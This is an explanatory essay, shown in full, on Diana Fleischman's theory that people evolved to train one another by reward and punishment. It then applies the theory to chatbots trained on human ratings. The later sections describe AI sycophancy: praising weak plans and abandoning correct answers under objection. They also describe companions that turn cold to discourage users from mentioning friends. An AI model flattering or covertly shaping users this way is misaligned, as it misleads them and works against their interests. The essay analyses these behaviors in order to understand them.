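# Diana Fleischman's evolutionary behaviorism and AI that shapes human behavior

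## Learning by reward in animals, people and machines

Evolutionary behaviorism is a theory of social influence that the psychologist Diana Fleischman set out in 2016. It combines evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind as a product of natural selection, with behaviorism, the study of how reward and punishment change what animals and people do. Its central claim is that people evolved to train one another, mostly without noticing. Fleischman developed the theory for human relationships, especially romantic ones. Developers tune chatbots to give answers that people like, which raises the related question of whether pleasing users also changes them.

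Fleischman took her doctorate in 2009 at the University of Texas at Austin under David Buss, a founder of evolutionary psychology, and taught at the University of Portsmouth in England from 2011 to 2020. The University of New Mexico now lists her as a research assistant professor. Much of her research concerns disgust, hormones and sexuality. In *Disgust versus Lust* (2015), Fleischman, Hamilton and colleagues had 76 women rate disgusting or frightening material before or after an erotic film, and found that disgust dampened arousal more than fear did. According to episode notes on Podchaser for an interview from her Portsmouth years, she had a newer interest in the border between evolutionary psychology and behaviorism. She also writes for the public and co-hosts the Aporia podcast. When the magazine Prospect profiled her in 2023, she was working on a book called *How to Train Your Boyfriend*.

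### Conditioning, reinforcers and shaping

In operant conditioning, the consequences of a behavior make it more or less frequent. A new employee who gets a laugh for a joke in a meeting will probably joke again, but will stop after a few jokes are met with silence. In classical conditioning, a neutral thing comes to seem pleasant or unpleasant because it repeatedly appears with something that is, whatever the learner does. Someone who has had painful fillings may tense up at the smell of a dentist's waiting room. Both kinds of learning often happen at once, as when the employee who gets the laugh tells more jokes and also comes to like the colleague who laughed.

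*An evolutionary behaviorist perspective on orgasm* (Fleischman, 2016) defines a reinforcer as any stimulus that makes a behavior more frequent, longer or more intense. A compliment that doesn't change behavior is therefore not a reinforcer. Intentions don't matter under this definition, so a scolding that makes a child misbehave more is a reinforcer even if the parent meant it as punishment.

Primary reinforcers, such as food, warmth, sex and sleep, are rewarding without any learning. A secondary reinforcer becomes rewarding after being paired with a primary one. Fleischman gives the example of clicker training, in which a trainer clicks while giving a dog food for some behavior. After enough repetitions, the click can motivate the dog even when no food follows.

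It is not always easy to tell whether a reward is primary or secondary. Behaviorists would class a smile as secondary, since a baby tends to see smiles while someone is feeding or holding it. Fleischman points to an experiment in which infants two to seven months old learned to prefer sounds that came with a smile. She concludes that smiles may be rewarding from the start, or at least that infants are born ready to link them with food and warmth. The experiment cannot clearly separate these possibilities, because even a two-month-old has already seen many smiles while being fed.

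Shaping means changing someone's behavior step by step by choosing its consequences. A trainer who wants a dog to roll over first rewards it for lying down, then only for lying down with a lean to one side, then only for a lean that tips it onto its back. By rewarding whichever variation comes closest to the goal, she gets the dog to do something it had never done before.

Under variable reinforcement, a behavior is rewarded only some of the time, and it persists longer after rewards stop than if it had been rewarded every time. People quickly give up on a lever that has always delivered a reward and suddenly does not, but slot machine players have learned to expect losing runs. A common explanation for this persistence is that players cannot clearly tell when rewards have stopped, because twenty losses in a row look much like ordinary play.

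Consequences can also discourage behavior. Negative punishment does this by removing something pleasant, and "negative" refers only to the removal. Fleischman's example is the silent treatment, which penalizes the offending behavior and cuts off the attention that may have been sustaining it. It works only on someone who values the other person's company. In Prospect, her everyday examples of punishment are a sharp word or withheld attention, and her examples of reward are eye contact, affection, or turning the conversation toward something that makes the other person feel good.

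People do not learn everything by reward. In a 2012 foreword to *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), a collection of papers by the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, David Palmer points out that people driving to Boston do not wander about, getting a little closer on each trip. They look at a map or ask someone. Skinner called this rule-governed behavior and contrasted it with behavior shaped directly by its consequences. The distinction matters for any system that works in words, because a chatbot can change what someone does by giving directions or an argument, without any conditioning.

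### Why behaviorists and evolutionary psychologists worked apart

Skinner and his colleagues wanted general laws of learning. They drew their principles almost entirely from rats and pigeons, and they deliberately studied arbitrary laboratory acts, such as pressing a lever, rather than what each species does in the wild. If a rat using its paw and a pigeon using its beak produce the same learning curves, the law probably does not depend on the animal's anatomy, and it is reasonable to try it on people.

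Evolutionary psychologists argued mainly against this style of explanation. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) describe a view they call the Standard Social Science Model, in which the mind starts nearly empty and a few all-purpose mechanisms, with names like "learning" and "imitation", fill it from outside. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) say the model's most consequential error is to assume that these mechanisms are "equipotential", or equally ready to learn anything. They see the mind as a large set of specialized mechanisms, each of which natural selection built for a problem that hunter-gatherers faced repeatedly. They think "which instincts caused the learning?" is a better question for students to ask than whether instinct or learning caused a behavior.

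Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) give the argument in detail in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*. No single standard of success fits every problem, because choosing a good mate and choosing good food require different criteria. An all-purpose learner would also have too many possibilities to consider, since each new factor multiplies the combinations. And some facts can't be learned within one lifetime. Certain plant toxins that an adult liver handles easily can harm an embryo, but a pregnant woman can't learn from experience to avoid them, because she eats thousands of compounds, early miscarriages often pass unnoticed, and anything she did beforehand might have been the cause. Natural selection could, in effect, compare the results across thousands of generations, and Ermer and colleagues think this produced the food aversions and nausea of early pregnancy.

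The pregnancy case is convincing, but it concerns a setting where feedback is late, rare and unclear. In social life, feedback is usually frequent and clear, and a frown or a laugh comes within a second or two of the remark that provoked it. These conditions are close to ideal for learning by consequences. So even if the argument against all-purpose learning is right, reward and punishment could still play a large role between people, provided evolution partly determined what counts as a reward.

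Animal trainers had already found limits to general laws of learning. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained performing animals in Hot Springs, Arkansas, reported these limits in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). Teaching material from Macmillan describes the best-known cases, in which the Brelands used food to train pigs and raccoons to pick up oversized coins and put them in a bank. The pigs sometimes pushed the coins about with their snouts instead, and the raccoons rubbed them together in their paws. Both were handling the coins as their species handles food, a tendency the Brelands called instinctual drift. According to the University of Central Arkansas' *Evolutionary Influences*, even the successful acts at their "IQ Zoo" relied on instinct, since a "dancing" chicken was scratching for food and a guitar-playing duck was dabbling.

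Later experiments showed that evolution affects what an animal learns easily as well as what it slips back into. Rats, whose ancestors often foraged in the dark, learn to avoid a new taste more readily than a new sight. In *Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?*, Burke (2014) describes his own work on regent honeyeaters, Australian birds that feed on nectar. The birds found it much easier to learn to avoid a feeder where they had just found food than to return to it, the opposite of what a simple law of reward predicts. This makes sense for a bird that feeds from flowers, which are empty after a visit. After a delay long enough for wild flowers to refill, the preference reversed. All the birds had grown up in captivity, so they had no experience of how fast flowers refill. A related species that also eats insects tended to avoid the last feeder when the food was nectar but not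 when it was invertebrates, although the task was otherwise identical.

Results like these count against equipotential learning, but less against Skinner himself than his critics supposed. Palmer quotes him comparing reinforcement, which keeps or discards new forms of behavior by their consequences, with natural selection, which does the same with mutations. Skinner also argued that conditioning evolved because inborn responses are not enough. An animal can evolve to salivate when food touches its tongue, but what edible things will look like is not fixed in advance, so the animal needs a capacity to learn that part. He cited the Brelands with approval and called their conclusions "plausible, and not disturbing". Palmer, a loyal reader of Skinner, blames the misunderstanding partly on Skinner's choice of animals and tasks, and partly on how quickly he could get a pigeon to do almost anything.

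On the other side, Ermer and colleagues also concede that the mind probably contains some fairly general mechanisms, as long as these work together with specialized ones. The 2014 paper *From computers to cultivation* grants that evolutionary psychologists do not deny learning, but argues that their picture of a mind adapted to a past environment keeps turning the debate into one between evolved and learned behavior. Burke thinks the quarrel over specialized modules matters little in practice, because fewer than 1% of the papers that two leading evolutionary journals published in 2013 dealt with it or with the related idea of the brain as a computer.

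More recently, behaviorists have also called for a merger. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* (2024) lists several authors who want to join the analysis of behavior to evolutionary theory. The two complement each other fairly naturally, since behaviorism describes how consequences change behavior and evolutionary theory helps explain why a given consequence is rewarding to a given animal.

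### How people's ratings train a chatbot

Palmer remarks in passing that a computer program that varied its behavior and kept the variants that earned reward could, in principle, produce any sequence of behavior within its limits. Training on human feedback, which helped turn language models into chatbots, works somewhat like this.

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer a question or follow a request. Developers then adjust it so that it produces more of the answers that people rate highly. In its classic form the procedure has four steps:

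1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. People compare the answers and mark the one they prefer.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns from many thousands of such comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and gives each answer a score.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

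The reward model usually uses a short formula to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. Because the scores predict what people would pick, a high score does not guarantee that an answer is true or useful.

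For the same reason, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts away from the model they started with. The reward model only approximates human preferences, so a chatbot trained hard enough to raise its score can learn to give answers that the reward model rates highly but people would not. Some developers use another AI model to make the comparisons, and some train the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

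Training a chatbot by reward resembles operant conditioning, but only to a degree. Kinds of answers that earn reward become more frequent, which is all the definition of a reinforcer requires, and the procedure works whether or not the chatbot feels anything. The score also resembles a dog trainer's click because it stands in for something else, in this case the approval of a person who is no longer present. But a dog has to learn what the click is worth, whereas engineers build the pursuit of the score into the training algorithm.

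One known result of this training is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or praise users more than the facts or their interests warrant. For example, a chatbot may call a weak business plan excellent, or apologize for a correct answer and replace it with a wrong one when the user objects. This can happen without any intention to flatter. Raters like to see their own views confirmed, and they cannot check every fact. If they choose agreeable answers slightly more often than the quality of those answers warrants, the reward model learns to favor agreement, and the last step of training makes the chatbot more agreeable. The strength of the tendency varies by model and test.

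People's ratings change the model during training, but the model can also change people when they use it. Its internal settings normally stay fixed during a conversation, although its replies respond to what the user writes, while the user goes on learning. A warm reply may make someone more likely to come back, confide more, or hold on to the opinion that was praised. If it does, it is a reinforcer in the behaviorist's sense, whether or not anyone designed it as one. The two kinds of influence can also form a loop when a company collects its users' ratings and trains the next version on them. But a rating records only which answer someone liked at that moment, so finding out whether the answer changed the person requires looking at what they did next.

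## The theory that people evolved to train one another

In her 2016 paper, Fleischman develops the theory using the example of sexual pleasure, one of the strongest rewards that people can give each other. She argues that natural selection attached pleasure to behavior that helped our ancestors reproduce, and that people then evolved to use this pleasure to influence what others do and feel. In her view, a partner's visible pleasure is itself rewarding to see because it shows that the partner is open to influence. Fleischman treats orgasm as the top of a continuum of sexual pleasure. Much of her argument also applies to milder rewards, such as compliments and attention.

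### Why some things are rewarding

Animals that enjoyed doing useful things did them more often and left more offspring. Fleischman therefore suggests thinking of evolution as an agent that sets how pleasant each behavior feels according to how much it helps the animal. The pleasure should also vary with need and scarcity. Water is more pleasant to a thirsty person, and people especially enjoy salt, sugar and fat, which were scarce for most of human history. She likewise predicts that people will enjoy sex more when partners are hard to find.

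If pleasure tracks usefulness, the same thing should not be equally rewarding to everyone. Fleischman expects parental praise to be a primary reinforcer for children but less so for adults, and attention from attractive people of the opposite sex to matter most during the reproductive years. She interprets the experiment on infants and smiles in the same way. A baby's main problem is to keep a caretaker engaged, and a smile shows that what the baby just did is working.

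Her evidence on sex and status comes from rhesus macaques. Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005) found that male macaques would give up some of their juice to look at pictures of females' genitals or high-ranking males' faces, but not the faces of low-ranking monkeys. Lacreuse and colleagues found that females' preference for looking at male faces was strongest when the females were most fertile. Platt told Fleischman that the sexually inexperienced males had not learned to associate either kind of picture with food or sex, which makes a purely learned preference less likely. However, a monkey that has lived with others may have learned in some other way that watching powerful males is useful. The amount of juice the monkeys gave up measures only how much they wanted to look, and animals also watch what they fear.

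Fleischman uses error management theory to explain differences between men and women. The theory holds that when two kinds of mistake do unequal harm, natural selection favors a bias toward the less harmful one. Smoke alarms have such a bias. If a missed fire does harm M, a false alarm does harm F and the chance of a fire is p, the alarm should sound whenever p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently, p > F / (F + M). If a missed fire is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of fire is above 1%.

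A man loses little by having sex that cannot lead to conception, but missing a chance to conceive is a large evolutionary loss. Fleischman therefore expects men to reach orgasm easily and in many circumstances. Sex was riskier for ancestral women because it could lead to nine months of pregnancy and about three years of breastfeeding, and because women are more vulnerable to sexually transmitted infections. She expects that women evolved to find a narrower range of sexual behavior rewarding.

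The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd defends a well-known rival to this account, arguing that female orgasm is a by-product of the early development that both sexes share, as male nipples are. Fleischman cites Lloyd for the finding that most women do not reach orgasm through intercourse alone. But Fleischman reasons that evolution can eliminate pleasures that bring no benefit, so the existence of female orgasm is evidence that it rewards something useful. However, natural selection reliably removes a trait only if the trait is costly, so female orgasm could persist without being useful, as male nipples have.

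Comparisons with other animals are also uncertain. Fleischman infers from ejaculation and facial expressions that in many other species only males consistently have orgasms. According to *The female orgasm and the homology concept in evolutionary biology*, the sex researcher Alfred Kinsey and his colleagues likewise thought that female orgasm was rare or absent in most mammals, but admitted they lacked adequate criteria for identifying it outside humans. Primatologists began to study behavioral signs of it in female primates only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The idea that people shape one another doesn't depend on the answer, because a pleasure can help people influence others whatever its origin.

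### How pleasure becomes influence

People have sex even when conception is impossible, such as during pregnancy, after menopause or with partners of the same sex. Fleischman thinks this is because sexual pleasure also strengthens relationships. It may help parents forgive each other's mistakes or unequal effort, and so stay together while a child needs both of them. She also points to baboons, where a female may befriend a male who protects her and her young, and mate with him when she is fertile. She and two colleagues have proposed that sexual pleasure with same-sex partners evolved partly to strengthen alliances, which helped people survive violence, illness and food shortages.

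Fleischman bases her prediction about couples on animal training. A dog that sits reliably doesn't need a reward every time, but a trainer who wants to save a fading behavior should reward any hint of it. Affection can fade too, so she expects orgasm to be more likely or more intense after a strain on the relationship, such as an absence or a threat from a rival. Some studies link frequent orgasm during intercourse to intimacy and satisfaction, but another found a link with the partner's attractiveness and not with the quality of the relationship. Frequency alone can't settle the matter, since on her account a couple might have few orgasms either when the bond is weak or when it is strong enough to need little reward. A study that followed couples through separations and reunions would be a better test.

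Influence starts with classical conditioning. Two people who give each other pleasure come to value each other's face, smell, voice and company, so each has something to give or withhold. Fleischman therefore expects the silent treatment to hurt more from a sexual partner. She thinks small withdrawals of touch or eye contact can shape behavior more subtly.

Fleischman uses biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of the extended phenotype to explain why natural selection would favor such influence. A phenotype usually means an organism's body and behavior. Dawkins extended it to the effects of the organism's genes on the outside world, including on other organisms. For example, the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* infects rats, but its main host is the cat. Infected rats become more attracted to the smell of cat urine, so cats are more likely to eat them and pick up the parasite. In Dawkins's terms,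 the change in the rat's behavior is part of the parasite's phenotype.

A second example, the Bruce effect, involves two members of the same species. A pregnant mouse that smells an unfamiliar male loses her pregnancy and soon becomes fertile again. This may be an adaptation of hers, but Dawkins argues that it can also be an adaptation of the male's, since he gets an earlier chance to mate with her. Fleischman concludes that people can similarly extend their phenotypes into one another's minds, including through sexual pleasure.

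The analogy is weaker for people than for parasites. *Toxoplasma* does not learn to change rats, whereas a person may learn from experience that sulking works. Influence counts as an extended phenotype only if it depends on the influencer's genes, and the paper contains no direct evidence that human shaping does. A parasite and a rat also have opposed interests, while partners often share a home and children. Fleischman accounts for this with David Buss's distinction between strategic interference, obstructing another person's goals, and strategic facilitation, advancing them. Natural selection would also have acted on the people being influenced. Someone whom anyone could train would do badly, so if people evolved to shape others, they probably evolved some resistance as well.

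Buss had also identified six tactics that romantic partners use to get their way: charm, the silent treatment, coercion, reasoning, regression (such as sulking or whining) and debasement (acting humble or submissive). Fleischman argues that each can be seen as a form of shaping. Charm includes affection, compliments, gifts and promises to return a favor, most of which are easy to recognize as rewards. The silent treatment is negative punishment. She gives no detailed account of the other four, but coercion and regression fit her argument well. For example, when one partner whines until the other gives in, the end of the whining rewards giving in.

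Conditioning explains reasoning less well. Someone who changes his mind because of a good argument is like a driver who reads a map, because no one has to reward him first. A promise is a mixed case, because it comes before the behavior it is meant to encourage and works only if the other person understands and believes it. Couples often use language in this way to influence each other, and conditioning can explain only part of that influence.

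According to Fleischman, jealousy leads people to punish a partner's infidelity. She expects men to respond more to sexual infidelity, because they might raise another man's child, and women to be slightly more sensitive to emotional infidelity, because it could mean a partner is about to invest his time and resources elsewhere.

In the last step of the argument, the person who gives pleasure learns from an intense response that the partner is sensitive to reward, particularly from them. Fleischman compares such a partner to a lockbox that few combinations can open, which gives its owner less reason to worry about theft. In a study by Ellsworth and Bailey (2013), men were more satisfied with their relationships when their partners showed more intense orgasms, and women who had more intense orgasms saw their partners as more invested. But people in happy relationships may have better sex,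 and they may enjoy pleasing someone they love without wanting to influence them. Fleischman thinks the value of the signal also helps explain why people sometimes fake orgasms. If faking is easy and common, however, the signal is weaker evidence that a partner is really attached.

### Shaping without knowing it

Fleischman argues that people are rarely aware of shaping each other, and that their influence may work better when it is covert or unconscious. If a woman told her boyfriend that she was being affectionate to train him, she would probably seem manipulative, and he might resist. In a survey by Meston and Buss, people very often said they had sex out of attraction, for pleasure or to say "I've missed you", and very rarely said they did it to manipulate someone. Fleischman suspects that people either don't know their motives or won't admit them. She suggests that natural selection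 may even have favored ignorance of one's own tactics because it made them more effective.

The survey therefore cannot test the theory. Few people would report hidden motives whether such motives are common or almost nonexistent, so a low number of reports is not evidence for or against the theory. If many people had reported manipulating their partners, that would also have seemed to support it.

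Shaping does not require self-deception. A woman who smiles when her husband cooks is shaping him if he then cooks more often, even if she smiles only because she is pleased. Researchers could study this without asking anyone about motives, by recording what one partner does, how the other responds, and whether the first then does it more or less often.

Such a study could show that couples train each other, but not that they evolved to do so. If sulking gets results, people will learn to sulk more, so two partners with only a general ability to learn could end up training each other. To support the evolutionary claim, researchers would need to find something that general learning does not predict. For example, people might respond more strongly to reward and punishment in the relationships that mattered most for reproduction, even when they had experienced just as much of both in other relationships.

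Two of the three questions at the end of the paper relate to this idea. Fleischman asks whether the silent treatment or distance hurts most when it comes from the people who give someone the most sexual pleasure, and whether signs of orgasm are most rewarding when they come from the people who matter most to someone's evolutionary interests. Her third question is how sexual pleasure strengthens same-sex bonds in different settings. The question about the silent treatment looks the easiest of the three to study, but people tend to love and depend on the partners who give them pleasure, so a good study would have to separate these influences. Fleischman acknowledges that scientists have yet to investigate many of her ideas.

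Evolutionary psychology as a whole faces similar complaints. The summary of Fleischman's talk *Evolutionary Psychology: An Introduction* mentions critics who call the field deterministic, reactionary and unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence could count against it. She promised to discuss "legitimate concerns" as well as misunderstandings. The debate continues. The Buss Lab's publication list includes *Beyond Falsifiability*, a 2026 reply by Costello, Buss and colleagues to Geary and Moore in *American Psychologist*.

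*Introductory editorial to 'Orgasm'*, by Klimaj and Safron, opened the special issue containing Fleischman's paper. They write that the variety of human sexuality is compatible with an evolutionary view if flexibility itself evolved. This is reasonable, but almost any pattern of behavior is compatible with flexibility, so the theory's more specific predictions, such as stronger pleasure after a separation, are better tests of it.

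### From theory to relationship advice

Fleischman presented the theory in a University of Cambridge seminar in January 2019, *How to train your boyfriend*, which shared its title with the book she was planning. In September 2020 she spoke at the *SSC Online Meetup*, an event for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, where she described people as "intuitive behaviorists" who use reward and punishment without having studied them. The summary of the talk extends the theory beyond couples to relationships, emotions and mental health in general. On this view, anger is partly a way of changing someone else's behavior.

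An instinct for training others does not make a person good at it. A parent who gives in to whining unintentionally teaches a child to whine. Fleischman's paper states that reward is better than punishment at motivating and at shaping new behavior, yet she told Prospect that punishment is easier. Punishment may be tempting because it often stops a behavior at once, while the benefits of reward take longer to appear. If so, natural selection could have given people an urge to influence others without making them choose the method that works best in the long run.

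The book does not appear to be out yet. According to Prospect, Fleischman argues in it that people constantly try to shape each other's behavior, so they might as well think about how to do it wisely. She recommends relying mainly on reward, which she considers better for a lasting, happy relationship.

She believes the advice is particularly useful for women because they tend to be more interested in shaping men than the reverse. The 2016 paper describes both sexes as using pleasure and punishment to influence their partners, so it does not establish this difference. But the claim fits her longer-standing views. In *Interview with Diana S. Fleischman* (Radtke, 2014), conducted in 2011, she called herself a "difference feminist", who supports equal opportunities but thinks that men and women differ in skills, motivations and goals. She added that opportunities should suit each individual's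 wants and needs, and not depend only on sex.

People shape each other anyway, which is a good reason to pay attention to how they do it but does not by itself justify any particular method. Fleischman's husband, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he would never regard something as good just because it evolved. A habit of shaping others can likewise be natural and still be unfair to them. A preference for reward does not fully solve the problem either, since people can use affection or praise to get a partner to act against his own interests.

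Fleischman suggests that influence works better when it is covert, but she is unusually open about it with her husband, Miller. She told Prospect that when she loses her temper, he sometimes replies that this is "bad training" and that he won't do what she wants. The exchange is a joke, but it fits her suggestion, since he recognizes the punishment and refuses to go along with it. Openness may make shaping less effective, but it also gives the other person a chance to object.

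## What Fleischman has said about technology, and what her theory implies for AI

Fleischman has discussed sex robots, dating apps and other technologies that reward people, but she does not appear to have published a view on whether AI that shapes its users is benign, dangerous or both. Her theory still suggests which features of a chatbot are likely to influence people, and in what ways a chatbot is not comparable to a human partner. These are inferences from the theory, not her opinions.

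### Sex robots, dating apps and Skinner boxes

Around 2018 the online magazine Jacobite published *Uncanny Vulvas*, Fleischman's essay on sex robots. A podcast interview based largely on the essay covered the arguments that the rising costs of courtship will drive men to sex robots, that the robots could be used to treat dangerous men, and that women's sexual behavior will change as a result.

The interview also covered objections. Courtship may cost women more than men, in which case the first argument should apply to women too. Robots might embolden dangerous men instead of satisfying them, and prescribing robots to such men might stigmatize everyone else who uses one. Learning theory somewhat supports the worry that robots could embolden these men. A meal makes an animal less hungry for a few hours, but it also makes the animal more likely to repeat whatever it did to get fed.

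Another objection came from the cartoon *Futurama*, in which a mock educational film warns that people who can date robots stop trying to achieve anything. This is awkward for Fleischman, who said in an interview at a New York meetup, published on the blog Putanumonit (2019), that it is good that men do so many things to impress women. A machine that satisfied men without effort on their part would remove one reason for doing those things, though others would remain, since men also want children and the respect of their friends.

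Other researchers have made a similar argument about courtship. PsyPost describes an evolutionary account of virtual "girlfriend experiences", paid services that imitate a romantic relationship. Meeting in person takes money, effort and physical presence. Online subscriptions remove some of these requirements, and AI companions go further because they are always available and adapt entirely to the user. According to this account, users get something like a relationship while avoiding rejection, conflict and compromise.

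Fleischman's views on other technologies vary with what the technology does. She has called cultured meat "our best hope" of preventing animal suffering, and she strongly supports screening embryos for genetic risks and traits. She was less impressed by the dating app Tinder. She told the meetup it was a shame that people thought so little about what they wanted. Since users know only someone's face and how far away they are, she said, "you may as well be a raccoon". In an essay for the media company Pirate Wires, Fleischman (2023) asked why women give each other such bad advice in online forums.

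Fleischman most clearly links technology to conditioning in an undated podcast by Singularity University, which teaches about emerging technology. The topics included using Skinner boxes to condition ourselves toward better behavior. A Skinner box is a chamber in which an animal can earn food by pressing a lever or pecking a disk, while the experimenter controls when the food arrives. A person could build a simple version by setting a phone to play a favorite show only after a run. This use is benign because the person being conditioned also chooses the goal and can change the rules.

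Fleischman also advocates work on existential risk, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. She told the meetup that at her first effective altruism conference, in 2014, she saw a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about advanced AI. He spoke about the trillions of people who might live in the future, and she didn't understand the talk or like it. She changed her mind after an exercise in which she looked into someone's eyes and imagined them as a person she loved, then as a very poor person on the other side of the world, and then as a person in the far future who would like to exist. She doesn't single out AI in this account, and supporting work on existential risk doesn't commit her to any view about chatbots that train their users.

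### How a chatbot could reward and punish

The rewards Fleischman listed for Prospect include turning a conversation toward something that makes the other person feel good. A chatbot can do this in any reply. If a user shares a poem, gets warm praise and then shares more poems, the praise may well have reinforced the sharing.

Fleischman expects the rewards people value from each other to change with age. If the same is true of rewards from chatbots, praise from a parent-like chatbot should influence children more than adults, and a flirtatious persona should influence young adults more than old ones. To test these predictions, researchers would need to allow for other differences between age groups, such as experience with computers and time spent alone.

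It is less clear how much a chatbot's attention should be worth. At the meetup, Fleischman suggested that children like being bounced because a parent can hardly do anything else while doing it, so bouncing signals total attention. By that reasoning, a chatbot's attention should be worth very little, since the same system can answer millions of people at once. But people may respond to the usual signs of attention, such as a quick and detailed reply, without considering how much effort the reply took.

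The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks gives a reason to expect this in Built In's *Love in the Age of AI*. He describes grooming as an exchange of time and attention that primates use to build alliances. Monkeys and apes pick through each other's fur, and people can do much the same by gossiping over coffee. Our ancestors only ever heard language from other humans, so they had no need to evolve doubts about whether a speaker was a person. Brooks says a machine that talks as we do therefore gets "a free pass" into this part of human psychology.

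Most users know that a chatbot is a program, so Brooks's account works best as a claim about feelings that persist despite that knowledge. In his account, attention creates a bond, and a companion that is always attentive should create a strong one. In Fleischman's theory, attention also changes particular behaviors, but only if it follows some of them and not others. Both could be right. A bond would make the companion's later approval more valuable, just as affection between partners makes the silent treatment hurt more.

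Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) observe in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that AI systems increasingly provide companionship. An AI companion that turns cold after a user mentions other friends could discourage the user from mentioning them, which would be negative punishment. The effect should depend on how much the user values the companion, and people also differ in how sensitive they are to punishment. Fleischman told Prospect that her husband is "incredibly sensitive to punishment", so she has to be careful how much of it she uses. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could learn how sensitive a user is, which would be as useful for manipulating that person as for being considerate.

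Withdrawal is a risky tactic for a commercial product, because an annoyed user can close the app. Companions that never express disapproval may be more common. Friends and partners teach each other what is hurtful or dull by reacting badly to it. Someone who spends much of the day with a companion that responds happily to everything gets fewer of these corrections. On Fleischman's theory, a chatbot might change its users partly by replacing people who would have shaped them.

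Users may also enjoy seeing that they can influence a chatbot, just as Fleischman thinks people enjoy seeing that they can influence a partner. They see this when the chatbot drops a habit on request or remembers a nickname, but it would do the same for anyone. In Fleischman's comparison, the chatbot is a lockbox that opens to every combination, so its responsiveness is not a sign of loyalty. Her theory implies that users who keep this in mind should find the responsiveness less rewarding.

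### The chatbot's missing interests

The largest difference between a chatbot and a human partner is that a chatbot has no genes and no evolved interests. Therefore, neither the benefits our ancestors gained from shaping others' behavior nor Dawkins's extended phenotype can explain why a chatbot flatters. Its effects on users do not depend on its developers' genes in the way that a rat's attraction to cat urine depends on the genes of a parasite infecting it.

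The training objective and the developer's aims have to fill the gap. The objective determines which replies become more common, and the developer chooses it, usually for some mix of usefulness, safety and profit. Buss's distinction between strategic interference and strategic facilitation still applies if it refers to the company's goals and the user's. A company that charges a flat monthly fee may do well from a customer who solves a problem in five minutes and leaves, while one that sells advertising earns more if the customer stays for an hour. Either company could benefit from the same praise, so praise alone does not show whose interests it serves.

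Evolution still matters on the user's side because it helps determine what people find rewarding. Users also help train chatbots. Fleischman told the meetup that she thinks about children training their parents much as she thinks about women training men, and that a toddler's father might react differently to a meltdown if he saw it as manipulation. She also suggested that parents who hit their children train them to be better liars. She based this on a talk linking physical punishment to skill at lying, and acknowledged that genes could explain part of the link. By analogy, users who give low ratings to unwelcome answers may train a chatbot to hide unwelcome facts.

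A simplified example shows how little bias this requires. Suppose a chatbot starts by giving equal numbers of frank and flattering replies. Users approve 60% of the frank ones and 75% of the flattering ones, and the developer trains the next version to produce each kind in proportion to the approvals it received. If f is the share of flattering replies, their share in the next round is 0.75f / (0.75f + 0.60(1 − f)). Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of flattering to frank replies by 0.75 / 0.60, or 1.25.

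| Rounds of training | Flattering replies | Replies that users approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 56% | 68.3% |
| 5 | 75% | 71.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 73.5% |

After ten rounds the odds have grown by a factor of 1.25 to the tenth power, or about 9.3, so roughly nine replies in ten are flattering. Users picked the replies they liked, and the developer saw approval rise by six percentage points, which looks like an improvement. Nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The same formula describes natural selection between two types of organism when one leaves 25% more offspring, so the example also illustrates Skinner's comparison between reinforcement and evolution.

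A smaller bias has the same effect more slowly. If users approved 62% of flattering replies instead of 75%, flattery would take about 67 rounds to reach a 90% share. Developers can also intervene. If reviewers threw out one in five of the flattering replies that users had approved, and none of the frank ones, the effective approval rate for flattery would fall from 75% to 60%, and its share would stop growing. To reduce flattery, the reviewers would have to reject more than one in five.

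Real training is more complicated than this example. The penalty for drifting away from the original model slows such changes, and developers can reward accuracy directly. Some users dislike flattery, and a reply can be both frank and kind. The example shows that the effects of a steady preference can accumulate, but not how much a particular chatbot will flatter its users. It also leaves out the chatbot's effect on them.

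### Shaping and persuasion

A chatbot can change people by shaping or by persuasion. Shaping works through the consequences of an act, while persuasion uses reasons or appeals that come before it. Suppose a woman is thinking of leaving her job. A chatbot that lists the advantages of leaving is trying to persuade her. If it responds warmly whenever she talks about leaving and flatly whenever she talks about staying, and she talks about leaving more as a result, it is shaping her.

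Constant praise is poorly suited to this kind of shaping. A dog that gets a treat whatever it does will not learn to roll over, and a user who gets the same praise for every idea has no reason to favor one over another. Such praise could still reward using the chatbot, since the user gets it every time. A chatbot that agrees with everything may therefore bring people back and strengthen the opinions they already express, without moving them toward any goal of its own. To move someone in a chosen direction by reward, it would have to praise selectively, as a trainer does.

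Praise can persuade as well as reward. If the woman drafts a resignation letter and the chatbot calls it excellent, she may send it because the compliment felt good or because she now believes the letter is excellent. Researchers could separate these effects by telling some users that the chatbot praises every draft. For those users, the compliment would carry no information about the letter, so any remaining effect would more likely come from reward.

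Fleischman's account of how she came to care about existential risk illustrates that persuasion involves more than argument. She was unmoved by Yudkowsky's case about trillions of future lives, but an exercise that involved eye contact with one person changed her view. The exercise was an emotional appeal that came before the change, and no one had to reward her for small steps toward the new view. A chatbot could make a similar appeal by asking a user to imagine a particular person in detail.

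## Experiments and usage data on chatbots that flatter and persuade

The researchers discussed below measured how people respond when a chatbot flatters them or argues with them, so their results bear on Fleischman's theory, though none of them set out to test it. To show that a chatbot shapes its users, researchers would have to make its approval depend on a particular behavior and measure whether users then do it more often. They would also have to keep measuring after the approval stops to show that the training lasts.

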